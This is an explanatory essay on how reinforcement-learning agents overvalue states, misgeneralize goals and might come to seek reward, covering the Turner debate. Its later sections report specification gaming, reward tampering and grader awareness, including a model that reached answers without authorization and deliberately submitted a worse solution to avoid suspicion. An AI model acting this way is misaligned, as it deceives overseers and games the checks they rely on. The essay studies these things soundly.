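The examples outside games are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from human therapists' choices to value a patient resisting a compulsion for a minute. In real treatment, such exercises get longer until the patient recovers. The AI therapist would lose its source of reward when the patient recovered, so it might keep repeating the one-minute exercise. A provider that noticed could correct this fault, but the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

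Van Roy describes a possible remedy, learning a reward function and a value function together from people's choices, so that a preference for the top of the ladder can count as value. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example a small error in the separation is enough to cause the failure.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

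Designers sometimes reward progress, because an agent learns slowly if it receives a reward only at the end. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can fail in the same way. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution in 1999. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on their paper, explains it with a simpler bicycle example. Each move along a path brings a reward of −1, and reaching the goal brings 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move forward, going one step forward and one step back brings 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the same loop brings 2 − 4 = −2, as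 it did before the designer added anything.

In general, the designer gives each state s a *potential* Φ(s) and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of the state it enters and loses that of the state it leaves. Along any path, the potentials of the states in between cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, the additions change the return from s by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does:

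new value of s = old value of s − Φ(s)

Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one. A Brown University (2024) lecture adds that the condition is also necessary for the guarantee to hold in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all reward changes that preserve the best policies.

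The conflated reward lacks the subtracted term. In the three-state example, suppose the designer uses the full value function as the potential. Staying at the instrumental goal adds 97.06 and subtracts 97.06, so the agent still gets −1. Moving on to the terminal goal yields −1 + 99.03 − 97.06 = 0.97. Returning from the terminal goal to the common state also yields 0.97, as does each attempt to leave the common state, on average. The immediate reward is therefore enough to identify the best action at each step. If the designer adds the value without subtracting anything, the agent receives 97.06 again on every step it spends at the instrumental goal, although most of that value comes from a reward of 100 that it never collects.

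This guarantee holds only if the subtraction is exact. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that an agent can safely use the *optimal advantage* as its reward. The optimal advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. But Marklund and colleagues report that in the same study, agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have done without the guarantee, relying on simpler shaping that can change the best policy.

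For a Q-learning agent, adding rewards based on a potential function Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to its initial estimates for every action in each state s. If a designer overrates the top of the ladder and uses that judgement as the potential, the agent in effect starts by overvaluing the top, which it can correct through experience. If the designer instead gives the same amount as an ordinary reward for reaching the top, a high estimate is accurate, so experience gives the agent no reason to lower it.

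## Which part of a trained agent directs its behaviour

A robot that values the lamp room at 8 and the charger room at 2 goes to the lamp room because it picks the door with the higher estimate. Other agents have value estimates that play no part in their choices, so they can overvalue something without pursuing it. Still others have no explicit value estimates and can pursue the wrong thing without having overestimated its value.

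### Choosing by estimate, by policy or by planning

A Q-learning agent acts directly on its estimates. If a programmer lowers the robot's estimate for the lamp room from 8 to 1, the robot goes to the charger room on its next run. If the programmer deletes the estimates, the robot has no basis for choosing between the doors.

In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimates only help to train a separate policy, or *actor*. After each action, the algorithm computes an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the result was than the critic predicted. Training then makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

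Suppose the policy chooses each door half the time. The critic correctly values the corridor at 5 but overvalues the lamp room at 8. The robot enters the lamp room and the episode ends without reward. If the algorithm uses the critic's estimate for the room, the advantage of entering it is 0 + 8 − 5 = 3. If it uses the actual return instead, the advantage is 0 + 0 − 5 = −5. So the critic's error makes the policy favour the lamp's door only when the algorithm uses the critic's estimate for the room.

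PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, usually mixes the two calculations. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the general formula, in which a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the actual return. For the lamp room it comes to:

advantage = (1 − λ) × 3 + λ × (−5) = 3 − 8λ

The critic's error therefore favours the lamp's door only if λ is below 0.375. At 0.95, a common setting, the advantage is −4.6.

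Overvaluing the corridor does less harm. If the critic valued it at 12 instead of 5, the advantage of each door would fall by 7. Individual updates would be noisier, but their average effect on the policy would be the same.

PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can change the policy. Training maximizes the average of:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

A is the advantage, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising the action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. So a mistaken advantage can shift the policy only a little at a time, though the shifts add up if the critic keeps making the same mistake.

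After training ends, a developer can delete the critic and the agent will act exactly as before. If the critic's error has already made the policy favour the lamp's door, that preference remains after the critic is deleted. Correcting the critic instead would not change this preference unless training resumed.

Planners use learned predictions when choosing an action. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, simulates how a game might continue and uses a learned value to score the positions it reaches. MuZero, its successor, also learns the model it uses for the simulation. A planner can head for an overvalued position just as a Q-learning robot heads for an overvalued room. Looking further ahead can remove the error. If the robot simulates one step beyond entering the lamp room and correctly predicts that the episode will end without reward, it no longer relies on the estimate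 of 8. But the planner still relies on its estimates for the positions where the simulation stops.

### When a better model of the world makes things worse

Planning can also make a mistaken prediction of reward more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers model-based agents that have a transition model and a reward model, such as PlaNet. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the predicted rewards along the way.

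Such an agent's transition model predicts what actions lead to. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the agent's reward predictions are systematically biased, improving the transition model may make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

Suppose someone swaps the robot's two doors at random before each run, and the robot's map tells it correctly which door is which with probability q. Its reward model predicts 8 for the lamp and 2 for the charger, when the actual rewards are 0 and 10. The robot picks the door that its map says leads to the lamp, so it reaches the charger only when the map is wrong:

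average reward = 10 × (1 − q)

The robot averages 5 with a useless map (q = 0.5), 1 with a map that is right 90% of the time, and 0 with a perfect map.

The argument is hypothetical and does not apply to every bias. If the reward model overrated the lamp at 8 but correctly predicted 10 for the charger, a better map would help. A robot that kept learning from its rewards might also benefit, because with a better map it would reach the lamp room more often and correct its prediction sooner.

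### An agent that runs past what its critic values

CoinRun is a video game in which the player must get past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin. Two studies used it to examine the value estimates of actor-critic agents. In the earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for about two billion steps. One neural network computed both the policy and the value estimate. Since the coin was the only reward, they could read the estimate as the agent's chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for time.

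They looked for errors at steps where the advantage was unusually high or low. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. If 95% was accurate, the false coin made the estimate 3 percentage points too high. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a saw. Each error lasted a single step, which was too short to affect the agent's behaviour.

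Hilton and colleagues also edited the network to make the agent blind to saws. The agent failed 0.37% of levels by hitting a saw before the edit and 12.76% afterwards. The policy and the critic both relied on the same network's object detection, so this does not show that the policy used the critic's value estimate. A false coin that lasted longer might also have misled both without either influencing the other.

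In the later study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An agent that has run past the coin to the end wall will get no reward if it stays there, so a high estimate at the wall is an overvaluation.

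But the agent did not act on this estimate. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stopped there or turned back. This agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, because its policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

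Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic generalized differently. In training, moving right led to both the wall and the coin, so there was no way to tell from the rewards which of these mattered. The critic's high estimates at the wall were correct during training because the coin was there. They became overvaluations only when the coin was moved for testing, after the policy had stopped learning from the critic. The overvaluation therefore cannot explain why the agent ignored the coin in these tests.

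The researchers found similar behaviour in other games:

- Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. It did so 89% of the time.
- An agent whose only reward came from opening chests collected far more keys than it needed.

The policy was compared with the critic only in CoinRun, so the results from the other games show that the policies were misdirected but not that the agents overvalued anything.

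Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that more varied training prevented it. The maze agents needed more variety, and kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

### Following a bad guide

A trained agent does not necessarily change its behaviour when it observes its reward falling. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It receives a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

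In the test, the researchers replaced this partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. Its inputs included its past reward, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake.

With its weights frozen, the agent could respond to falling reward only if it had learned to do so during training. The original partner always knew the right order, so following that partner had never produced a series of negative rewards, and nothing in training would have taught the policy when to stop.

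The test measured the agent's behaviour and score, not how much reward it expected. A critic could have predicted the negative rewards accurately while the policy kept following the partner. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider variety of partners so that it would learn which ones to copy.

An agent that keeps learning can recover from a similar mistake. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered.

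### Language models with and without a critic

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning. The model is the policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. On a maths problem, the model may receive a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

PPO trains a critic alongside the model to estimate, partway through an answer, how likely the model is to succeed. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes this critic as a second network as large as the model itself. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) avoids the cost by having the model answer the same question several times and using the group's average reward in place of the critic's estimate:

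advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO has no critic, so it cannot inherit a critic's overvaluations. But it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalizes a good opening step if a later one ruins the answer. A critic that detected the error could limit the penalty to the later step.

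Critics fell out of favour after DeepSeek's R1 model achieved strong results with GRPO, which does not use one. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to critics' memory use, complexity and unreliable estimates. They compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers, because the critic reduces random variation. With more answers per update, random variation averages out but the critic's systematic errors do not.

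On maths problems, the size of this effect depended on how much PPO relied on its critic. In one version, the actual result had almost no weight in the advantage for the first token of a long answer, and GRPO outperformed PPO when each update used about 1,000 answers or more. In another version, the actual result had a weight of about half. PPO then did better with small batches, and the two methods tied at 256 answers or more. This supports the calculation for the lamp room, in which the critic's error affected the policy more when λ was low. However, systematic errors need not be overvaluations, and the study measured how they affected learning, not how often the critic's estimates were too high.

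Several other recent papers argue for bringing critics back. *S3AC* (2026) reports that its critic-based method beat a GRPO variant on every test with models of 35 and 397 billion parameters. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that a critic-based method's early advantage over GRPO shrank during training, and attributed this to an inaccurate critic.

A language model trained with a critic does not need the critic after training. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) therefore give the critic information that the model never sees, such as the correct answer. The critic can then judge the model's progress by comparing it with that answer, a method the model could not use to choose its own next step.

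*Unlocking the Critic* freezes the critic from an ordinary PPO run and continues training the model with the critic's adjusted estimate as the only reward. If the critic overvalues a kind of reasoning, the reward is misspecified, just as it is when a reward function is learned from the choices of people who overvalue something.

### Value-like representations inside language models

A language model may also form something like a value estimate within its network, even if it never had a separate critic. Researchers look for one in the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

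In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B while it played a game much like the corridor task, with two choices in a row and a reward only after the second. Q-learning described its choices better than a model based only on immediate reward. One feature of the activations had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's temporal-difference errors, and Llama played worse when the researchers switched it off. Switching off the least correlated feature in the same layer did not make its play less like Q-learning. These results suggest that a language model can learn values from rewards described in its prompt.

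In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for "value neurons" that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In one model, they set to zero the 1% of neurons in a layer that best predicted success. This cut accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tested, while removing randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. They also tested factual recall in one layer, and removing the value neurons there had little effect on it.

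But a neuron can be necessary for reasoning without representing value. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that their method may have selected neurons with unusually large activations. The neurons also predicted success only moderately well. They averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for a prediction based only on question length.

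In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a clearer effect on behaviour in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They compared the model's activations before and after the point where a paragraph satisfied the rule, and called the average difference the "value axis".

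Pushing the activations towards high value as the model worked on maths problems made it more confident that it would succeed and less likely to reconsider its approach. Pushing them towards low value had the opposite effect. Raising the value this way is much like creating an overvaluation, because it makes success seem more likely without improving the model's reasoning.

Training could also raise the model's confidence for irrelevant reasons. The researchers trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, then asked them to write code with that word in function and variable names. The names had no bearing on whether the code would work, but the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when the researchers raised the value directly.

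However, raising the value of one option in a list did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis represents confidence in what the model is already doing, not how desirable an option is. If so, an overestimate might make the model persist with a bad plan but would not explain why it chose that plan.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a representation that affects choice. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks and scored each task based on these choices. A direction in the model's activations predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. By shifting one task's activations up along this direction and the other's down, they could change the probability of choosing a given task from about 1% to 99%. Shifting the activations in a random direction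 had no effect.

This is strong evidence that the representation influences the model's choices. But the scores come from those choices, not from any reward that followed, so a high score is not a prediction of reward and cannot be an overestimate of it. To find an overvaluation that directs a language model's choices, a study would have to identify a representation that both predicts reward and controls which option the model picks. Neither study shows both for the same representation.

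### Overvaluation or a misdirected policy

Showing that an overvaluation directs behaviour requires evidence that an estimate is too high and that the agent acts on it. Few of these findings provide both:

| Case | Is the estimate too high? | Does it direct the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in roulette | Yes, by more than $22 a bet | Yes |
| False coin in CoinRun | Probably, by 3 points for one step | No |
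| CoinRun with the coin moved | Yes, at the end wall | No, the agent runs past the wall |
| Mazes, and keys and chests | Not measured | Unknown |
| Spheres with a bad guide | Not measured | Unknown |
| Ngo and colleagues' planner | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |
| Qwen's value axis, pushed upwards | Probably, because the researchers raised it | It affects persistence, but not choice between options |
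| Gemma's preference direction | Not shown to predict reward | It controls choice |

Researchers can describe the CoinRun and sphere agents as pursuing the wrong goal without claiming that they overvalue it. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by what an agent does and can do, so the agent need not represent a goal internally. An agent that follows a bad guide meets the definition even if it does not estimate where the guide will lead it.

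## Whether trained agents come to want reward

The agents in CoinRun and the sphere game learned to pursue something other than reward. Some researchers expect more capable agents to pursue reward itself, while others think training gives them little reason to. When people say an agent "wants" reward, they may mean that training selected its behaviour for earning reward, that it predicts reward, or that it aims at reward.

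The robot in the corridor shows how these differ. Suppose it has learned to go to the charger room, where it receives a reward of 10. A programmer then freezes its value estimates and opens a new door to a room with a button that gives a reward of 20 without charging the battery. Training selected the robot's habit of charging because it earned reward, and the robot correctly predicts a reward of 10 from the charger. But its estimate for the new door is 0, so it keeps charging and passes up the larger reward.

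Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, proposes a test for the claim about aims. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets lots of reward and also reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For the robot, the test would be a choice between the button and a charger that no longer brings reward.

The definition covers only what an agent chooses, so an agent can be a reward optimizer without representing reward internally. If the robot were still learning, with a step size of 0.5, and sometimes opened a random door, its estimate for the button room would rise to 10 on the first visit and 15 on the second. It would then prefer the button, although it has no concept of reward.

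### Selected for one thing, aiming at another

Three years before Turner's essay, Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguished between being optimised for something and optimising for it. Engineers can optimise a bottle cap for its purpose, but the cap has no goals. Evolution selected people for replication, and people care about related things, such as starting a family. But Mikulik points out that if they cared about replication itself, far more of them would donate sperm or eggs.

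Mikulik imagines a case much like CoinRun, in which an agent learns to reach maze exits that are always red. When the exits in new mazes are blue, the agent may skilfully navigate to red objects instead.

He also argues that reward cannot be the policy's objective, because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward, which only changes the policy between actions. This goes too far if it means that an agent cannot aim at reward. People can try to win a competition whose results they will learn weeks later. Mikulik allows that a policy might contain an accurate representation of the reward, which would be enough for it to aim at reward in the same way. His argument does show that reward does not become an agent's goal just because training used it.

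The ideas in Mikulik's essay came from joint work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*. One of his collaborators, Chris van Merwijk, later told Turner that the paper already contained Turner's basic point. Turner objected that the paper still calls the reward function an "objective", which he thinks misdescribes what reward does. Van Merwijk considered this a difference in terminology.

### What reward strengthens

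In Turner's main example, someone goes out for pizza with friends and takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward in their brain. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "It'll be fun to hang out with my friends" or the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. These thoughts are not about reward, so strengthening them does not make the person care more about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought and moved them a little closer to caring about reward itself.

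In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly. They include PPO and a simpler method called REINFORCE, which changes the policy's weights by:

α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely, and the return G determines how far they move. Reward is therefore a multiplier in the calculation, and the policy need not receive it as an input.

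Suppose the robot stands at a single door and either enters or stays outside. It enters with probability p, which depends on two features:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = w₁c + w₂m

Here c is 1 if the robot sees a charger behind the door, and m is 1 if the robot predicts that entering will bring reward. Each is 0 otherwise. When the robot enters and receives a reward R, REINFORCE adds α × R × (1 − p) to the weight of each feature that is 1.

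Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. With α at 0.1 and a reward of 10 for charging, the first successful visit raises the charger weight by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the robot has no concept of reward, m is always 0 and the weight on m stays at 0. If the robot predicts the reward, both weights rise by 0.5, and it becomes as likely to enter a room with a charger but no reward as one with reward but no charger.

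Any other feature present would gain just as much. Turner makes this point about an agent that earns reward for putting away trash in a room with blue walls. Someone who expects the agent to come to care about reward should explain why it would not come to care about blue walls.

Turner also denies that reward expresses how good an outcome is. He thinks designers should use reward to build the right habits of thought in an agent, as they already do to some extent in reward shaping. The rewards a designer adds for progress help the agent learn, but they do not mean that the designer cares about the rewarded moves for their own sake.

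Turner then considers an agent that puts away trash and discovers the button its trainer presses to reward it. If the agent pressed the button, it would become more inclined to press buttons and would put away less trash. An agent that cares about putting away trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as Byrnes's campaigner refuses the drug. Turner thinks this is why most people don't *wirehead*, or seize control of their own reward signal. He still expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary desire for reward.

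### Two arguments that training must produce reward optimizers

Convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will reach the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to people, learning would turn them into drug addicts. The high value of cocaine on the other side of the world would spread back, state by state, to where they are now, and they would set off to get it. This does not happen, because the theorems assume that the learner tries every action, and a real agent that did so would soon die.

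This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems settle the question. It is weaker for agents that can practise safely. A language model, for example, can attempt coding problems repeatedly in training and may find ways to cheat without endangering itself.

The other argument is that training keeps policies that earn high reward, so it should favour policies that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who aim at genetic fitness. Selection for reward also favours anything that correlates with reward. If an agent receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

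Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that the evolutionary comparison is weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for policies that earn reward. He expects a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first.

The two-weight robot shows when this would happen. After its first visit to the charger, both weights are 0.5. Suppose it next finds a room with no charger where a fault gives a reward of 10. It enters with probability 0.62. If it enters, the weight for predicted reward rises by about 0.38, to 0.88, while the charger weight stays at 0.5. It would then enter a room with reward and no charger with probability 0.71, and a room with a charger and no reward with probability 0.62. An accurate prediction of reward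 is the only feature accompanying reward that always matches it.

Christiano concluded that an agent would plausibly learn to value the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. He called this "an extremely strong condition", which seems right given how often designers misspecify rewards.

Byrnes would soften Turner's claim to say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. He answered that a close match between reward and the task early in training might be enough. The agent could come to want the task done, and once it was capable enough, it could avoid situations where the two differ, as Byrnes avoids highly addictive drugs.

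Lukas Finnveden thought this was plausible if the only big difference between the two arose when the agent seized control of its reward, but less plausible if small differences were everywhere. For example, a system that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

Byrnes replied that a slight advantage may not decide the outcome, because training has other biases. For example, many algorithms use *regularization*, which favours some policies over others regardless of reward. If doing the task fails to earn the most reward in one episode out of a hundred, a policy that always does the task may lose only 1% of the reward. Whether training would remove such a policy depends on the algorithm, and neither side offered an experiment to settle the question.

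### Agents that plan for reward

Turner's argument is weakest for agents that choose by predicting reward. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward signal. AIXI is a theoretical agent, impossible to build in full, that considers every computable world compatible with its experience and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner does not think any real training method produces something like it. He also does not expect reward optimization from programs that, like AlphaZero, search ahead and use a network to score the positions they reach. He guesses that whether an agent optimizes reward depends on how much of its computation is search when it chooses an action.

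Even an agent that plans for predicted reward may be aiming at something other than reward, because its reward model might have learned either that charging the battery brings reward or that the sensor's signal does. Both explanations fit the agent's experience equally well as long as the sensor goes off only when the battery charges. The agent can find out which is right by setting off the sensor without charging and seeing whether it gets reward.

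Suppose the robot finds a button that makes the sensor send twice its usual signal. Charging on each of the next 100 runs would bring a total of 1,000. If the signal is what counts, pressing the button on every run would bring 2,000. If charging is what counts, pressing it once brings nothing on that run, and going back to the charger for the other 99 brings 990. Trying the button therefore has the higher expected return if:

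2,000q + 990(1 − q) > 1,000

Here q is the probability that the signal is what counts, and any q above about 1% is enough. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that this kind of ambiguity would probably lead an advanced agent that plans for reward to interfere with how people provide it. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agent in control of its own reward would also have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. Both arguments assume an agent that already plans for reward. The dispute over policy gradients is about whether training produces such an agent, and Turner still thinks it is wrong to say that reinforcement learning does so by definition.

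The replies to Turner also discuss an agent that likes raspberries but foresees a high reward for eating a blueberry. Jacob Cannell argued that if the agent can predict how the reward would change it, it can also predict the reward, so it should eat the blueberry unless it has some other reason not to. Turner replied that people noticed vices lead to more vice long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuitry. An agent might similarly avoid the blueberry because it foresees that it would come to like raspberries less.

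The agent might instead eat the blueberry to protect its liking for raspberries, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests. If training keeps or discards whole policies according to their total reward, an agent can preserve its goal by earning as much reward as possible, without valuing reward for its own sake. If training strengthens whichever desire led to the reward, the agent can better preserve its goal by avoiding rewards for things it does not want. Byrnes suggested that the two predictions differ because they assume different kinds of training.

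### Reward as a measure of success

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) falls between Turner's position and his critics'. Its author posts as paul_dfr and is probably de Font-Reaulx, who has a website with almost the same name as the account and also treats reward as evidence of value. The post distinguishes *target states*, which an agent acts to bring about, from a *success metric*, the quantity it uses to represent how valuable a state is. For a person, eating an ice cream might be a target state, and the value that a reward signal in the brain conveys would be the success metric. The author agrees with Turner that agents typically do not learn to pursue reward as such, but thinks they still optimize for it as a metric.

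The main argument concerns agents that keep learning while they act. When the robot chooses between a familiar charger and an unexplored room, it must weigh the reward it expects now against what it might learn about better rewards. The author thinks this choice makes sense only if the agent is optimizing for reward, and that a force that merely pushed it towards certain states could not settle the conflict. The author also cites evidence that animals compare very different options on a common scale of value.

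This shows that the agent needs some scale on which to compare its options, but its value estimates may supply that scale, with reward serving only to correct them. In reply to a reader, the author explained that the metric measures success from the agent's point of view, not its designer's, and stands for whatever value we mean when we say an agent maximizes expected value. On that reading, the metric does not obviously have to be reward.

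The post's distinction also applies differently after training. A frozen agent no longer updates its estimates, so by the author's account it only pursues the targets it has already learned. Byrnes makes a similar distinction in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, where the whole system maximizes reward while the part that acts pursues its desires. Calling reward a success metric does not settle what that part will do if someone offers a trained agent reward without the task.

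### Agents that already know what reward is

In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward yet, so training could not strengthen them. He no longer endorses this argument for language models, which learn from human writing before reinforcement learning begins. That writing includes discussion of rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. In the two-weight example, m can be 1 from the start, so training can strengthen it along with everything else that accompanies reward.

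He gives two other reasons for considering reward optimizers more likely than he once did. A model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and act it out because it sees itself as a clever AI system. It also now seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one.

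In a later essay, Turner responds to people who took the spread of *reward hacking* as evidence against his original essay. Since 2016, researchers have used that term for two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, such as writing a program that returns the expected answers to the tests instead of computing them. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner says that almost all observed cases are specification gaming, and that his original essay was about reward optimization.

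A model can game a specification without thinking about reward. If it writes answers to match the tests in training and is rewarded for it, the policy-gradient update makes it more likely to do so again. But a model that does aim at reward will often game its specification too, so the behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

As evidence, Turner cites an experiment that Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that encouraged increasingly serious gaming, then gave it the chance to change its own reward function. Turner counts 8 trials out of 33,000 in which it did so. This suggests that gaming does not easily develop into tampering, at least in that model. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model aimed at reward, since Turner's definition of reward optimization includes any action that an agent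 chooses because it maximizes reward, and most such actions involve no tampering.

Turner has also set out what would prove his prediction wrong. A published study would have to show that a model, given a choice between increasing its reward signal and completing the task without that increase, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time in many different settings. The tendency would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, with no instructions or demonstrations to maximize reward. The model would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This last condition makes the test stricter than his definition of a reward optimizer, which would include an agent that always chose reward over finishing the task but never interfered with the source of the reward.

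A second prediction concerns the cause, since a model that met these conditions might be imitating stories about misbehaving AI. Turner would therefore want further evidence, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI, or an analysis showing that reinforcement learning alone had produced the result.

### Reading motives from a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention reward in it. Turner doubts that this reveals what they want. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may mean only that it wants to do well, or may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

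*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several cases of models reasoning about their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers. In one case that Anthropic documented, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly thinking about how others would judge its answer, but it was not simply maximizing its score, since it gave up part of that score to avoid suspicion.

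A model may also think about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of activations in Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, shifting the activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation helped it earn reward. This doesn't show that the model wanted reward, since a student who studies the marking scheme earns higher marks whether they care about marks, a job or the subject.

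### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They wanted a measure that did not depend on what a model writes, so their method changes those beliefs and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

To do this, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader gave higher scores to Python code that builds lists in a compact form called a comprehension, while users preferred explicit loops. Another set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models respond to the grader, because a model could then have copied that behaviour.

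The researchers had to set the grader against someone else because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. It could then write comprehensions to please users. When the two disagree, the model has to side with one of them. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of documents and compared how often the copies used comprehensions:

gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂

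R₁ is the share of programs that use comprehensions when the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and R₂ is the share when those preferences are reversed. The logit of R is ln(R / (1 − R)), which keeps the measure from flattening out when R is close to 0 or 1. If the logit of R₁ minus the logit of R₂ is positive, the model's programs match the grader's preference more than the users'.

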